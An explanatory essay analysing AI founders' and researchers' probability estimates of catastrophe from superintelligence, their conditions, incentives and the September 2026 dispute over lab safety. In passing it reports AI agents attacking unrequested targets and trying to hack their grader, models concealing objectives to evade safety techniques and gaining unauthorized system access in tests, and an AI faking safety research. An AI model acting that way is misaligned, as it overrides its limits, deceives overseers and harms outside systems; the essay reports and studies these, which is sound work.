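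An AI with bad goals might do poor safety research on purpose. Alexander replies that such an AI would still need good research, because it would want its successor to share its goals and not some third set. It would have to do the work properly and then show people a fake version, which is harder than doing the work badly, and people might catch it. He acknowledges a remaining danger, that safety research is an unusually hard skill to train and the helpful AI would come too late. He also says that most researchers who know the technical details best are more pessimistic than he is, and that his optimism may come from not understanding the methods well enough to see their flaws.

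Neither side has refuted the other. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that correcting many mistakes in weak systems doesn't prove that the last correction will work on a system strong enough to resist it. But that shows only that failure is possible. To establish that failure is the default, they must show that nearly every attempt would go wrong, and an argument about the range of possible values doesn't show that for systems people train deliberately.

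### Scott Alexander's staged estimates

Alexander puts numbers on this view in the same post. He gives a 50 percent chance that AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge work will exist by 2034. He gives the same odds that, within ten years of that, the world will pass a point of no return, after which people could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. If companies did only as much about safety as ordinary business incentives encourage, he would give a 50 percent chance that the first AIs past that point want to eliminate humanity. Given what companies do now, he puts the chance at 20 percent. If those AIs don't eliminate humanity, he gives a 30 percent chance that they permanently curtail its potential in some other way, perhaps under a regime with abhorrent values.

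Alexander reports his p(doom) as 20 percent, which evidently covers only the cases in which people don't survive. His 30 percent chance of another kind of lasting catastrophe applies to the 80 percent of cases in which people do survive, so it adds 24 points. The total chance of a lasting catastrophe is then 44 percent, which leaves 56 percent for a safe transition. The 20 percent figure omits more than half of the danger he describes.

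He also shows how adding a step to an old estimate can go wrong. He puts the chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause in AI development before the point of no return at 40 percent. If a pause removed the danger, his 20 percent estimate should fall to 12. He kept it at 20, partly because a pause would mostly delay the danger, and partly because he expects pauses mainly in worlds that were already safer.

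A hypothetical example shows how much the second reason matters. Suppose the worlds that get a pause would have had a 10 percent risk without it. The other worlds must then have a risk of nearly 27 percent for the average to be 20 percent. Eliminating the risk in the worlds with a pause lowers the average by only 4 points, to 16 percent. Alexander also admits another possible reason, which is that he may be too attached to a number that "doesn't sound too high or too low".

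### Doubt about the model itself

A breakdown can also be wrong as a whole, because the steps leave something out or the argument behind them is mistaken. A forecaster can allow for this by averaging over the possibility that the model is sound and the possibility that it isn't. If D is disaster and M means that the model is right, then:

P(D) = P(M) × P(D | M) + P(not M) × P(D | not M)

Carlsmith suggested to Soares, roughly, that instead of estimating the steps, a person could ask how likely it is that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI are right. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40 percent chance that they are, and puts the odds of disaster at 95 percent if they are right and 10 percent if they are wrong. The reader's total is 0.4 × 95 plus 0.6 × 10, or 44 percent. A reader who was 80 percent sure of their argument would get 78 percent. To stay at 95 percent, a reader has to be certain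 of the argument or expect disaster for other reasons too.

The same adjustment applies to very low results. Someone might accept the superforecasters' product of 0.2 percent but see a one-in-ten chance that the breakdown is badly wrong, in which case they would put the risk at 10 percent. Their overall estimate should then be about 1.2 percent, nearly all of it from the chance of error. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a one-in-ten-thousand risk reached by multiplying a string of steps.

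The correction needs a number for the case in which the model is wrong. That number has to come from overall judgement or a reference class, not from the model, so the final estimate still contains some of the guesswork that decomposition was meant to expose.

The blogger Liam Robins shows how large that final adjustment can be. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, set out to leave none of his assumptions unstated. According to the sequel he wrote a year later, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, he put probabilities on eleven claims, such as whether a superintelligence with the wrong goals would spare humanity, and they gave him a risk of about 37.5 percent. That seemed far too high to him. He then applied several discounts for bias and for factors that the model left out, and they brought it down to 3.38 percent. (The sequel doesn't match the title of the original, which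 has 2.76.)

The discounts cut his odds of disaster from 3:5 to about 1:29, a factor of roughly 17. They affected the answer more than most of the eleven claims could have. A year later his estimate rose to 17.42 percent, partly because he had changed his mind about some of the claims. He was right to show both the discounts and the steps, because readers can now dispute either.

### Whether founders show their steps

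No founder appears to have published a breakdown like Carlsmith's or Alexander's. Neither Musk nor Amodei has given a probability for each danger and shown how those probabilities add up to 20 or 25 percent. Researchers inside the companies, such as Carlsmith and Shah, have shown more of their reasoning.

A listener can still use Carlsmith's steps to work out what a founder would have to believe to reach his stated odds. Given his timeline, Musk would presumably put the first step at 95 percent or more, and companies are already building AI agents, so the incentives to build them are close to certain. With Carlsmith's numbers for the other steps, the result is 9.4 percent, less than half of Musk's 20. He could reach 20 by raising the alignment step from 40 to 55 percent, the trillion-dollar disaster from 65 to 75, and the permanent loss of power from 40 to 55. None of these changes is extreme,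 but his best-known argument, that a truth-seeking AI would want to keep people around, is a reason to lower the alignment step.

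## How the number depends on what people do

Several of Carlsmith's steps are decisions that people make, such as whether companies build dangerous systems and how governments react to early accidents. Amodei avoided giving a single figure on CNN in September 2026 because, he said, the odds depend on such decisions. According to The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*, Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, and added, "What percent chance do you think it is?" Amodei, who had answered a similar question with 25 percent a year earlier, replied that a figure like 10 percent made the outcome sound like a roll of the dice. He preferred to say that the chance of something going wrong is very low on the right paths and could be higher than 10 percent on the wrong ones.

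Unlike the odds of a die roll, the odds of a disaster with AI depend on what companies and governments do, and Amodei runs one of those companies. A single figure is still meaningful as an average of the odds under each course of action, weighted by how likely people are to take it.

### Two ways to reach 80 percent

With only two paths, the average is:

P(safe) = P(right path) × P(safe | right path) + P(wrong path) × P(safe | wrong path)

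Two invented forecasters, Ben and Chloe, both put the chance of a safe transition at 80 percent. Ben thinks people have a 70 percent chance of taking the right path. He puts the chance of safety at 95 percent if they do and 45 percent if they don't, so his total is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.8. Chloe thinks people have only a 40 percent chance of taking the right path, but she considers the wrong one less dangerous than Ben does. She puts the chance of safety at 98 percent on the right path and 68 percent on the wrong one, so her total is 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.8.

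| | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people take the right path | 70% | 40% |
| Chance of safety on the right path | 95% | 98% |
| Chance of safety on the wrong path | 45% | 68% |
| Overall chance of safety | 80% | 80% |
| Gain if the right path becomes 10 points more likely | 5 points | 3 points |
| Gain if the wrong path becomes 10 points safer | 3 points | 6 points |

The last two rows show why Ben and Chloe should want different policies. Ben should favor measures that keep people on the right path, such as a law that holds companies to their existing safety promises. Chloe should favor measures that help even when companies refuse to cooperate, such as safety techniques easy enough for a hurried company to adopt. This assumes that both kinds of improvement are equally hard to achieve, which they may not be. A listener who hears only "80 percent" can't tell which policy the speaker's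 beliefs support.

Amodei's new answer describes the danger on each path in words. It is more useful than his old figure for deciding what to do, but it doesn't say how likely he thinks people are to take the right path. The old figure depends heavily on that likelihood. If the risk were 2 percent on the right path and 50 percent on the wrong one, an overall risk of 25 percent would mean that he gave the wrong path a nearly even chance.

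### What Amodei counts as the right path

An answer about paths is uninformative if "the right path" just means whichever one turns out well. Amodei (2026) was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on the day of the interview. He calls on companies to slow how quickly they make their models more capable, without halting training. One reason he gives is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The other is an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

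Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei told Cooper that each step is harder than the one before and that the later ones may fail.

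He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to make AI systems follow human intentions. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying the dangers of AI on existing models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them. This is a good argument that extra time would be more useful now than in 2023, but weaker evidence that a year or two would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that lessons from today's models may fail on a system strong enough to resist correction.

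Slowing down can also be the wrong path. Amodei told Cooper that if "we" go too slowly, the wrong people will be in charge of the technology and the chance of things going wrong will be very high. In his essay, he identifies those people as authoritarian powers. So his account has at least three paths, which are going too fast, going too slowly, and the right one between them. It also covers a different outcome from the one Cooper asked about, which was the death of all humans. A dictatorship with superintelligence would probably leave most of them alive.

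Christiano shares the worry about rivals but sees it as a reason to slow down early. He thinks labs should stop improving their training algorithms now, because their security is too weak to prevent theft. If a lab waited until its models were dangerous and then slowed down, an adversary could steal the models or methods and race ahead. Christiano estimates that fixing the security would take at least months, and possibly 6 to 12 months (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

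Alexander's point that pauses would happen mainly in worlds that were already safer also applies to Ben's two paths, and may explain part of the 50-point gap between them. If so, pushing a reluctant industry onto the right path would improve the odds by less than 50 points.

Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down on the day he made it, according to NDTV. Both have also attached their own conditions to a good outcome. In *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?*, Shontell (2026) summarizes Altman's view that humanity can stay in control if the industry puts safety ahead of speed, competition and a stock market listing. After Coxon's resignation, Musk said the risks would keep growing with the models unless companies took more precautions. According to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*, he also wanted the leading companies to test each other's models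 before release and thought China might agree to take part. Neither man gave a probability that his conditions would be met.

### Christiano's coin flip

Christiano's estimates show how much a condition can change a number. People often quote him as giving AI a 50 percent chance of taking over within three years and a 10 percent chance within one, but the two figures come from different occasions and rest on different assumptions. The table compares them with the estimate he published in September 2026, when he joined the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation.

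| Date and occasion | Condition | Period | Risk that people lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 9, written statement | All things considered | One year | 4% |
| Sept. 9, written statement | All things considered | Three years | 15% |
| Nov. 9, first Hinton Lecture | Fastest and easiest development | None stated | "something like a coin flip" |
| Nov. 9, first Hinton Lecture | Realistic policy responses | Three years, from the context | "exceptionally high" |
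| Nov. 16, Patel's podcast | No explicit condition | One year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Nov. 16, Patel's podcast | Full speed, with no precautions that slow developers much | One year | "significantly more" than 10% |

In the lecture, Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with a president as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person facing the US military. He said the risk of this within three years was high. He then said that nobody has a quantitative model or a reference class for it, and that any number is someone's subjective opinion. Only after that did he give the coin-flip estimate, which applied only if people built AI as quickly as they could in the easiest way. He hoped the real probability was much lower because he did not expect them to do that.

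Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, introduced the recording by describing the risk as perhaps as high as 50 percent "if we don't take significant additional precautions". This condition is looser than Christiano's. A listener could take it to mean that present practice leads to a 50 percent risk, whereas Christiano was describing a faster and more careless course than the one he expects. Christiano also gave no deadline for the 50 percent risk. He mentioned three years in an earlier sentence about high risk, and it is natural, though not certain, to assume he had the same period in mind.

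The 50 percent risk on the fastest path and the 15 percent overall risk can both be right. If they cover the same three years, Christiano could have given the fastest path at most a 30 percent chance in September, because that would produce a 15 percent overall risk even if every slower path were safe. If he thought the slower paths carried a 5 percent risk, he would have given the fastest path about a 22 percent chance.

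His one-year figure seems to have risen from 4 to about 10 percent in two months, but his podcast remark is vague enough to fit either number, because 4 is also "more like" 10 than 1 in proportion. His other remarks are better evidence of a change. According to Mowshowitz, he told Patel that his view of how fast AI could advance had changed greatly because of AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science and a report on Anthropic's rate of progress by the company and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In Toronto he said that he now thought a sustained acceleration was around two-thirds likely, up from 50 percent two months earlier, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

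He also said, without giving a number, that the most likely cause of death for most people in the room was an AI accident. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, where he was speaking. For an AI accident to be more likely than cancer, a listener's chance of dying in one would have to be at least about one in five. That chance is over a whole lifetime, so it is compatible with 15 percent over three years.

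The deadlines were also imprecise. In the first lecture he saw meaningful risk within the next 6 to 12 months. The next evening he said 6 to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). In a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) describes his numbers as a way to communicate roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and they are about that precise.

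### Warnings that change the outcome

Pichai is optimistic partly because the risk depends on what people do. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025, he argued that if the risk were really high, people everywhere would come together to lower it.

Suppose the risk would be 40 percent if nobody reacted, and each percentage point of risk that people believe in leads them to take precautions that remove one point of real risk. A trusted forecaster who announced 40 percent would then bring the risk down to zero, and one who announced zero would leave it at 40. The only accurate public forecast is 20 percent, because it brings the risk down to exactly 20. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast can exist as long as people's reactions don't jump as the forecast changes. To find it, though, the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react.

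If people react only a quarter as strongly, the accurate forecast is 32 percent (40 minus a quarter of 32), and Pichai's remedy removes little of the danger. The reaction also has to come in time. Christiano told Patel that the labs' ways of assessing risk are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. Pichai's optimism could also weaken the reaction he is counting on, because people who feel sure that humanity will deal with the danger have less reason to act.

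Events in September 2026 partly support him. Coxon's warning drew more than 150 million views, and within days the heads of three rival companies agreed that the industry should slow down. Nobody had died in the Hugging Face incident, so people can evidently react to a danger before it does serious harm. But a slowdown is harder to carry out than to endorse. Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against one, and President Trump opposed mandatory limits, arguing that they could weaken the United States against China, according to Mint.

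A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can look like a false alarm afterwards. In the 1990s, programmers warned that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000, and companies and governments spent heavily on repairs. Very little went wrong. People still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was never much danger, partly because some countries that spent far less also had few problems. If superintelligence arrives safely after a long campaign of precautions, people will have a similar argument about those who gave a 20 percent chance of disaster.

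Founders face a further difficulty because they make some of the choices that affect the odds. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that people cannot sensibly assign odds to an action while they are deciding whether to take it. If Amodei said there was a 30 percent chance that Anthropic would act recklessly, he should obviously make it zero. He can give odds on what Google or the Chinese government will do, and estimate how safe the world would be if Anthropic slowed down and if it did not. An overall figure mixes these predictions with his own plans.

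### Whether the risk justifies going ahead

Altman refused to estimate the risk, but he said what would be too much. He told Shontell that taking a 10 percent chance of killing everyone this decade would be "unacceptable", and that nobody should take a risk "anywhere close to that" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety*, 2026). He also said that companies must not do anything that would risk losing control of the future to AI, which, taken literally, sets the acceptable risk of losing control at zero.

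Mint reports Altman's assurance that OpenAI had not taken a risk like the 10 percent one and would not. But he doubts that anyone can estimate the danger, so it is hard to see how he could know that it is below 10 percent. He could judge from what OpenAI's existing model Astra can do that it is no threat to humanity's existence. Its successors are harder to judge, and he said that no lab has solved alignment, the task of making AI systems act on human values. Christiano's September estimate for the whole industry, a 15 percent chance of losing control within three years, would be well over Altman's limit if Altman accepted it and applied the limit to loss of control.

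Altman has said what level of risk would be too high, but not what level would be acceptable. Bengio's limit is far stricter. Wiblin (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, quotes him as saying that even a 1 percent chance of something going really badly wrong is unacceptable. Altman opposes a general halt. He compared the fear of AI to the fear of machines during the Industrial Revolution and said that he would not want to return to the world before it. The comparison shows that people can be wrong to fear a technology, but the fear then was not that machines would kill everyone.

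Musk told Minton Beddoes in July that he could see no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots, and that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it. His reason, according to IT之家's *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026), was that the most likely outcome is unprecedented abundance for all. But a gamble can be a bad one even if the most likely outcome is good. At odds of 80 to 20, going ahead makes sense only if annihilation is less than four times as bad as abundance is good, with both compared to never building superintelligence. At 90 to 10, the limit is nine times. Many people would say that the death of everyone is worse than even the higher limit.

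The choice is usually between building now and building later. Amodei feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, and a little over 8 billion are alive. If superintelligence could prevent every death, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save more than 80 million lives on average. So even on an assumption that strongly favors building now, and counting only people alive today, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by about three-quarters of a point. Anyone who agrees with Amodei that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk should find that easy to accept, provided the delay doesn't simply let someone more reckless take the lead.

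### "Someone else will build it"

That proviso is the main argument for building superintelligence despite the danger. In its simplest form, the argument is that the technology is coming whether or not a particular company takes part, so a careful company does more good by joining the race than by staying out. This depends on how much difference one company makes, and hardly at all on the overall level of risk.

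Suppose the head of a company believes that the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent with her company in the race and 27 percent without it, because rivals would take its customers and do less safety work. By her estimate, staying lowers the risk by two points. A second founder puts the chance at 5 percent with his company and 4 percent without it, so by his estimate staying raises the risk by one point, even though his overall figure is much lower. A founder who quotes a frightening number and keeps building is therefore not necessarily a hypocrite. A company deciding whether to quit needs to know how much its presence changes the risk, while a government that could stop every company needs to know the overall level.

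Amodei uses the argument when he writes that not building the technology could place AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. Musk's version is more fatalistic. He signed an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause, and later founded xAI. In July 2026 he said that all roads seemed to lead to faster AI, and that a person could either be sad about it or join the club, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Elon Musk, interviu*. MyJoyOnline quotes him as saying, "even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't". If that is true, it shows only that staying out would not help. To argue that joining helps, Musk needs his separate claim that a truth-seeking AI would be safer than its rivals.

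One objection is that founders underestimate how much they speed up the race. Musk has described OpenAI, which he helped found in 2015, as essentially a counterweight to Google. People who left OpenAI later founded Anthropic, and Musk then started xAI. The founders of each new company could say it would be better than the existing ones, but it also gave those companies another rival to outrun. A founder who compares 25 percent with 27 has to include this effect in the 25.

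Another objection is that each company can be right about the effect of its own departure and the companies can still produce a terrible result together. Suppose five companies each correctly believe that leaving alone would raise the risk from 25 to 27 percent, but the risk would drop to 5 percent if all five stopped. Each has a sound reason to stay, yet by staying they keep the risk 20 points higher than if they all stopped. A company may therefore be justified in not quitting alone, but that doesn't excuse failing to seek an agreement to stop together.

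In a podcast that Tom Reed wrote up, Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, said one could probably list fewer than ten people whose consent would be enough for an agreement. They would include lab heads, leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. He complained that the lab heads don't want to hear this and will only take steps that others take with them. According to Constantin, Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. If Irving and Christiano are right, the people who argue that "someone else will build it" belong to a small group that keeps choosing to build it.

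The people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it. According to Shontell, in the warning that caused the alarm in September, the labs were accused of "gambling with our lives". The rocket that Minton Beddoes asked Musk about is a poor comparison because its passengers accept the danger, while nobody can decline to be on Earth when superintelligence arrives. Patients who die for want of a cure have not agreed to wait either, but most people think it is worse to impose a deadly risk on strangers than to be slow in bringing them a benefit.

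Societies impose some risks on people who never agreed to them, but a public authority usually sets the limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark is no more than one accident that damages a reactor's core per 10,000 years of operation, and no more than one large early release of radiation per 100,000 years. A 10 percent risk spread over the last four years of the decade comes to about 2.6 percent a year, roughly 260 times the benchmark for core damage. Core damage is also a far smaller disaster, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody directly.

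The comparison with reactors is imperfect because engineers calculate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, while a founder's figure is a guess. There are also other ways to make electricity, whereas superintelligence might bring benefits that nothing else could. Those larger benefits could justify more risk, but most of them would still be available after a safer delay. The lack of a good method is a weaker defense, because a regulator would not license a reactor if its owner said nobody could calculate the danger. Even Chloe's 2 percent risk on the right path, spread over ten years, would be about 20 times the limit for reactor core damage.

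## What the speaker stands to gain

The heads of AI companies have a stake in what people believe about the danger, just as a reactor's owner does. A regulator would not let that owner decide how safe the reactor is. The founders' stake can bias their stated odds in either direction, even if they are not lying. A founder who spends years telling investors why a project will work usually comes to believe it.

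A reassuring founder finds it easier to raise money, hire engineers and keep regulators away. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, and must make some of those payments even if demand falls. Huang sells the chips that the other companies need. He told CBS, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anyone else," and Tom's Hardware reports that he sees no need for additional rules.

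Warnings about extinction can also help companies sell AI. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio, a professor of communication, argues that companies worth trillions of dollars have to be selling something extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end humanity. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. He thinks the warnings work as advertising whether or not the speakers intend it. Richard Seymour makes a harsher charge in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He thinks insiders who predict extinction are really claiming that their work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment, and that their fantasy distracts people from the damage AI is already doing.

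A reputation for caution also attracts customers. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei has said that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster. If he is right, Anthropic can profit from worrying about safety without exaggerating the danger.

Some critics suspect that founders warn of danger to get rules that suit them. A giant company can afford expensive safety tests more easily than a startup can, and a limit on the pace of progress protects whoever is ahead. Amodei's plan to slow the industry includes both measures. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the documents for Anthropic's share sale that the company will let in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. That would fit a company protecting its lead,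 but also one that believed slowing down alone would only help a more reckless rival.

### The dispute of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He thought their safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

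Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible", although he hears those same people admit in private that they are afraid (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). If he is right, founders' public estimates of the danger are too low. His evidence is his own account of conversations that nobody else can check, and a person can fear something and still think it unlikely. But his claim is plausible, because Hinton, who has no company to protect, has admitted to giving a lower figure in public than the one he believes.

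Evan Hubinger, who then led Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon within two hours. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also said that the risk from existing models was low and that he was worried about future systems able to improve themselves. Most headlines left this out.

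Huang then questioned the motives of people who warn about a technology they are building. Their behavior made no sense to him, and he concluded, "So, they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", which might be political or "just attention-grabbing". He overlooked the argument that if they don't build it, someone less careful will. Coxon said that Anthropic's researchers reason this way, and he left because he no longer accepted the argument.

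Others read Hubinger's post as marketing. It appeared weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios reports that people widely took it for either a terrible gaffe or "a calculated dose of fear marketing". State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) gives the good reply that banks about to sell a company's shares want its staff to keep quiet, and no bank would want the head of alignment to announce that there is no plan. The resignation was not unusual either. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, had resigned in February with a letter saying that "the world is in peril". A company that recruits people who take extinction seriously will sometimes have one of them resign publicly.

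That reply refutes the idea that Anthropic planned the episode. It doesn't answer Serazio, whose argument works without a plan as long as customers and investors take "dangerous" to mean "powerful". His argument has a different weakness, because he describes AI as deeply unpopular, and it is doubtful that frightening people makes them want it more.

Coxon's campaign came under suspicion too. L'ADN's *Le tweet de Jacob Coxon, une vaste opération de manipulation ?* reports that the investor David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI policy chief, thought the *Wall Street Journal* must have known about the resignation in advance, and that Musk found it suspicious that a nearly inactive account could reach so many people. The news site Pirate Wires then reported that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had been arranging interviews for Coxon. Asked on Fox News whether he had worked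 with third parties, he had answered, "Not at all." Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the report did not challenge what he said about the risk. If the report is accurate, it is a reason to doubt his account of the publicity, but it has no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous.

Critics had accused Amodei of exaggerating long before there was a share sale to promote. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he replied that people could already verify some of his claims and that others would depend on the future: "we're not always gonna be right, but we're calling it as best we can." This is a reasonable defense of his forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, because anyone can check it, but it is much less useful for defending his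 25 percent estimate.

Advertising also explains statements that cost a company little better than it explains decisions that lose it money. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the lawsuits that followed. Anthropic evidently accepts losses for some of its principles, though that dispute was not about extinction.

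### What companies put in writing

Founders can say more or less what they like in an interview, but under American law investors can sue a company, its directors and its banks if the prospectus for a share sale is misleading or omits something important. On October 26, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed for its first public sale of shares. The table shows the filing alongside the company's August risk report and the remarks of its staff.

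| Statement | Danger covered | How likely |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Sept. 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Anthropic's risk report, Aug. 2026 | Catastrophic harm from research that AI carries out by itself | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Hubinger, Sept. 2026 | AI killing all humans within a decade | More than 10% |
| Amodei on CNN, Sept. 2026 | Things going wrong | "not all that high" |
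| Share-sale filing, Oct. 2026 | "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | "could" |

Anthropic's report assessed highly capable AI as it stood in August, while Amodei was talking about everything to come, so the first two rows need not mean that either he or the company was being dishonest. Hubinger himself cited the report when he called the current risk low. Amodei's shift from one in four to "not all that high" in the year before the share sale fits Coxon's claim about softened phrasing. But on the day of the CNN interview he also published his warning about a swarm of AI agents, which would not reassure investors.

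State of AI predicted in September that lawyers would translate the danger into business risks such as lawsuits, regulation and a damaged reputation, and Anthropic's IPO filing partly did this. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a passage in which Anthropic considers that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, and which ends with "could adversely affect our business". But the filing also mentions existential risk outright, as a concern raised "both within our organization" and outside it, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. That wording reports the worry without committing the company to it. Mowshowitz complains that the filing covers existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger quite a lot.

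Reporters emphasized the length of the risk section, which fills 93 of the 335 pages. The equivalent section of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three months after the company absorbed Musk's xAI, runs from page 26 to page 64. The difference in length is weak evidence about danger. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies commonly disclose a sprawling list of risks. Leaving out a danger can lead to a lawsuit, while including an unlikely one rarely does. For the same reason, the mention of existential risk shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought it unsafe to omit, but not how likely its managers think it is.

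The detailed admissions are more informative to an investor. Anthropic disclosed that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its safety research. It said the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, though it found no evidence that they were pursuing goals of their own. These disclosures describe present facts and carry legal liability. They support the worry behind Amodei's 25 percent, but not the specific number.

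Insurers could have provided an outside check, because an insurer that underestimates a danger loses money. Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### Who decides to build

Even if every founder spoke honestly, their figures could be too hopeful as a group, because people who think superintelligence will go well are more likely to build it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analyzed the general problem in a 2016 paper and called it the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, a group of scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish the details. Each scientist might judge carefully, but it takes only one to publish, and that will be whoever most underestimates the harm.

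Suppose five people each estimate the chance that superintelligence goes safely. Their errors are random, average out to zero and follow a bell curve with a spread (standard deviation) of 10 points. The most hopeful of the five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations, or about 12 points, too high. If the true chance is 70 percent, that person will typically say 82.

If each of the five builds only when their own estimate is above 80 percent, each has about a 16 percent chance of overestimating by enough to build. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58 percent.

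| People who could build | How far the most hopeful is above the truth, on average | Chance that someone builds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 16% |
| 2 | 6 points | 29% |
| 5 | 12 points | 58% |
| 10 | 15 points | 82% |
| 20 | 19 points | 97% |

Nobody in this example is reckless or biased, but the cautious people cannot stop the hopeful one from building by declining to build themselves. If building required the agreement of three of the five, the chance of it happening would be only 3 percent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others would decide, rather than act on their own judgement alone.

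Real founders fit the example imperfectly. They read the same research and anchor on one another's numbers, so they share some of their mistakes. If shared mistakes account for half the variance, the most hopeful of the five is only about 8 points above the group's average, but that average can itself be too high or too low. Founders also decide for reasons other than the odds. If ambition varies as much as hope does and counts as much in the decision, the excess over the average again falls to about 8 points.

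### Founders who were worried

Some people started AI companies because they were afraid of AI, as Musk partly did with OpenAI. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that all seven of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and say they left to build a company that put safety first. They believed that leading on safety required building advanced models. If fear draws people to start AI companies, the founders will tend to be those who overestimate the danger. By the same arithmetic with the sign reversed, the most worried of five people would be about 12 points too pessimistic.

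Even worried founders are likely to overestimate how much good their own company does. A founder in the last section thought that her company lowered the risk from 27 percent to 25. If five people estimate that kind of effect for their own companies, and their errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the most optimistic will overestimate it by about 2.3 points on average, which is more than the 2-point benefit she believes in. Selection therefore gives a reader little reason to raise Amodei's 25 percent, but some reason to doubt that Anthropic's presence makes the world safer.

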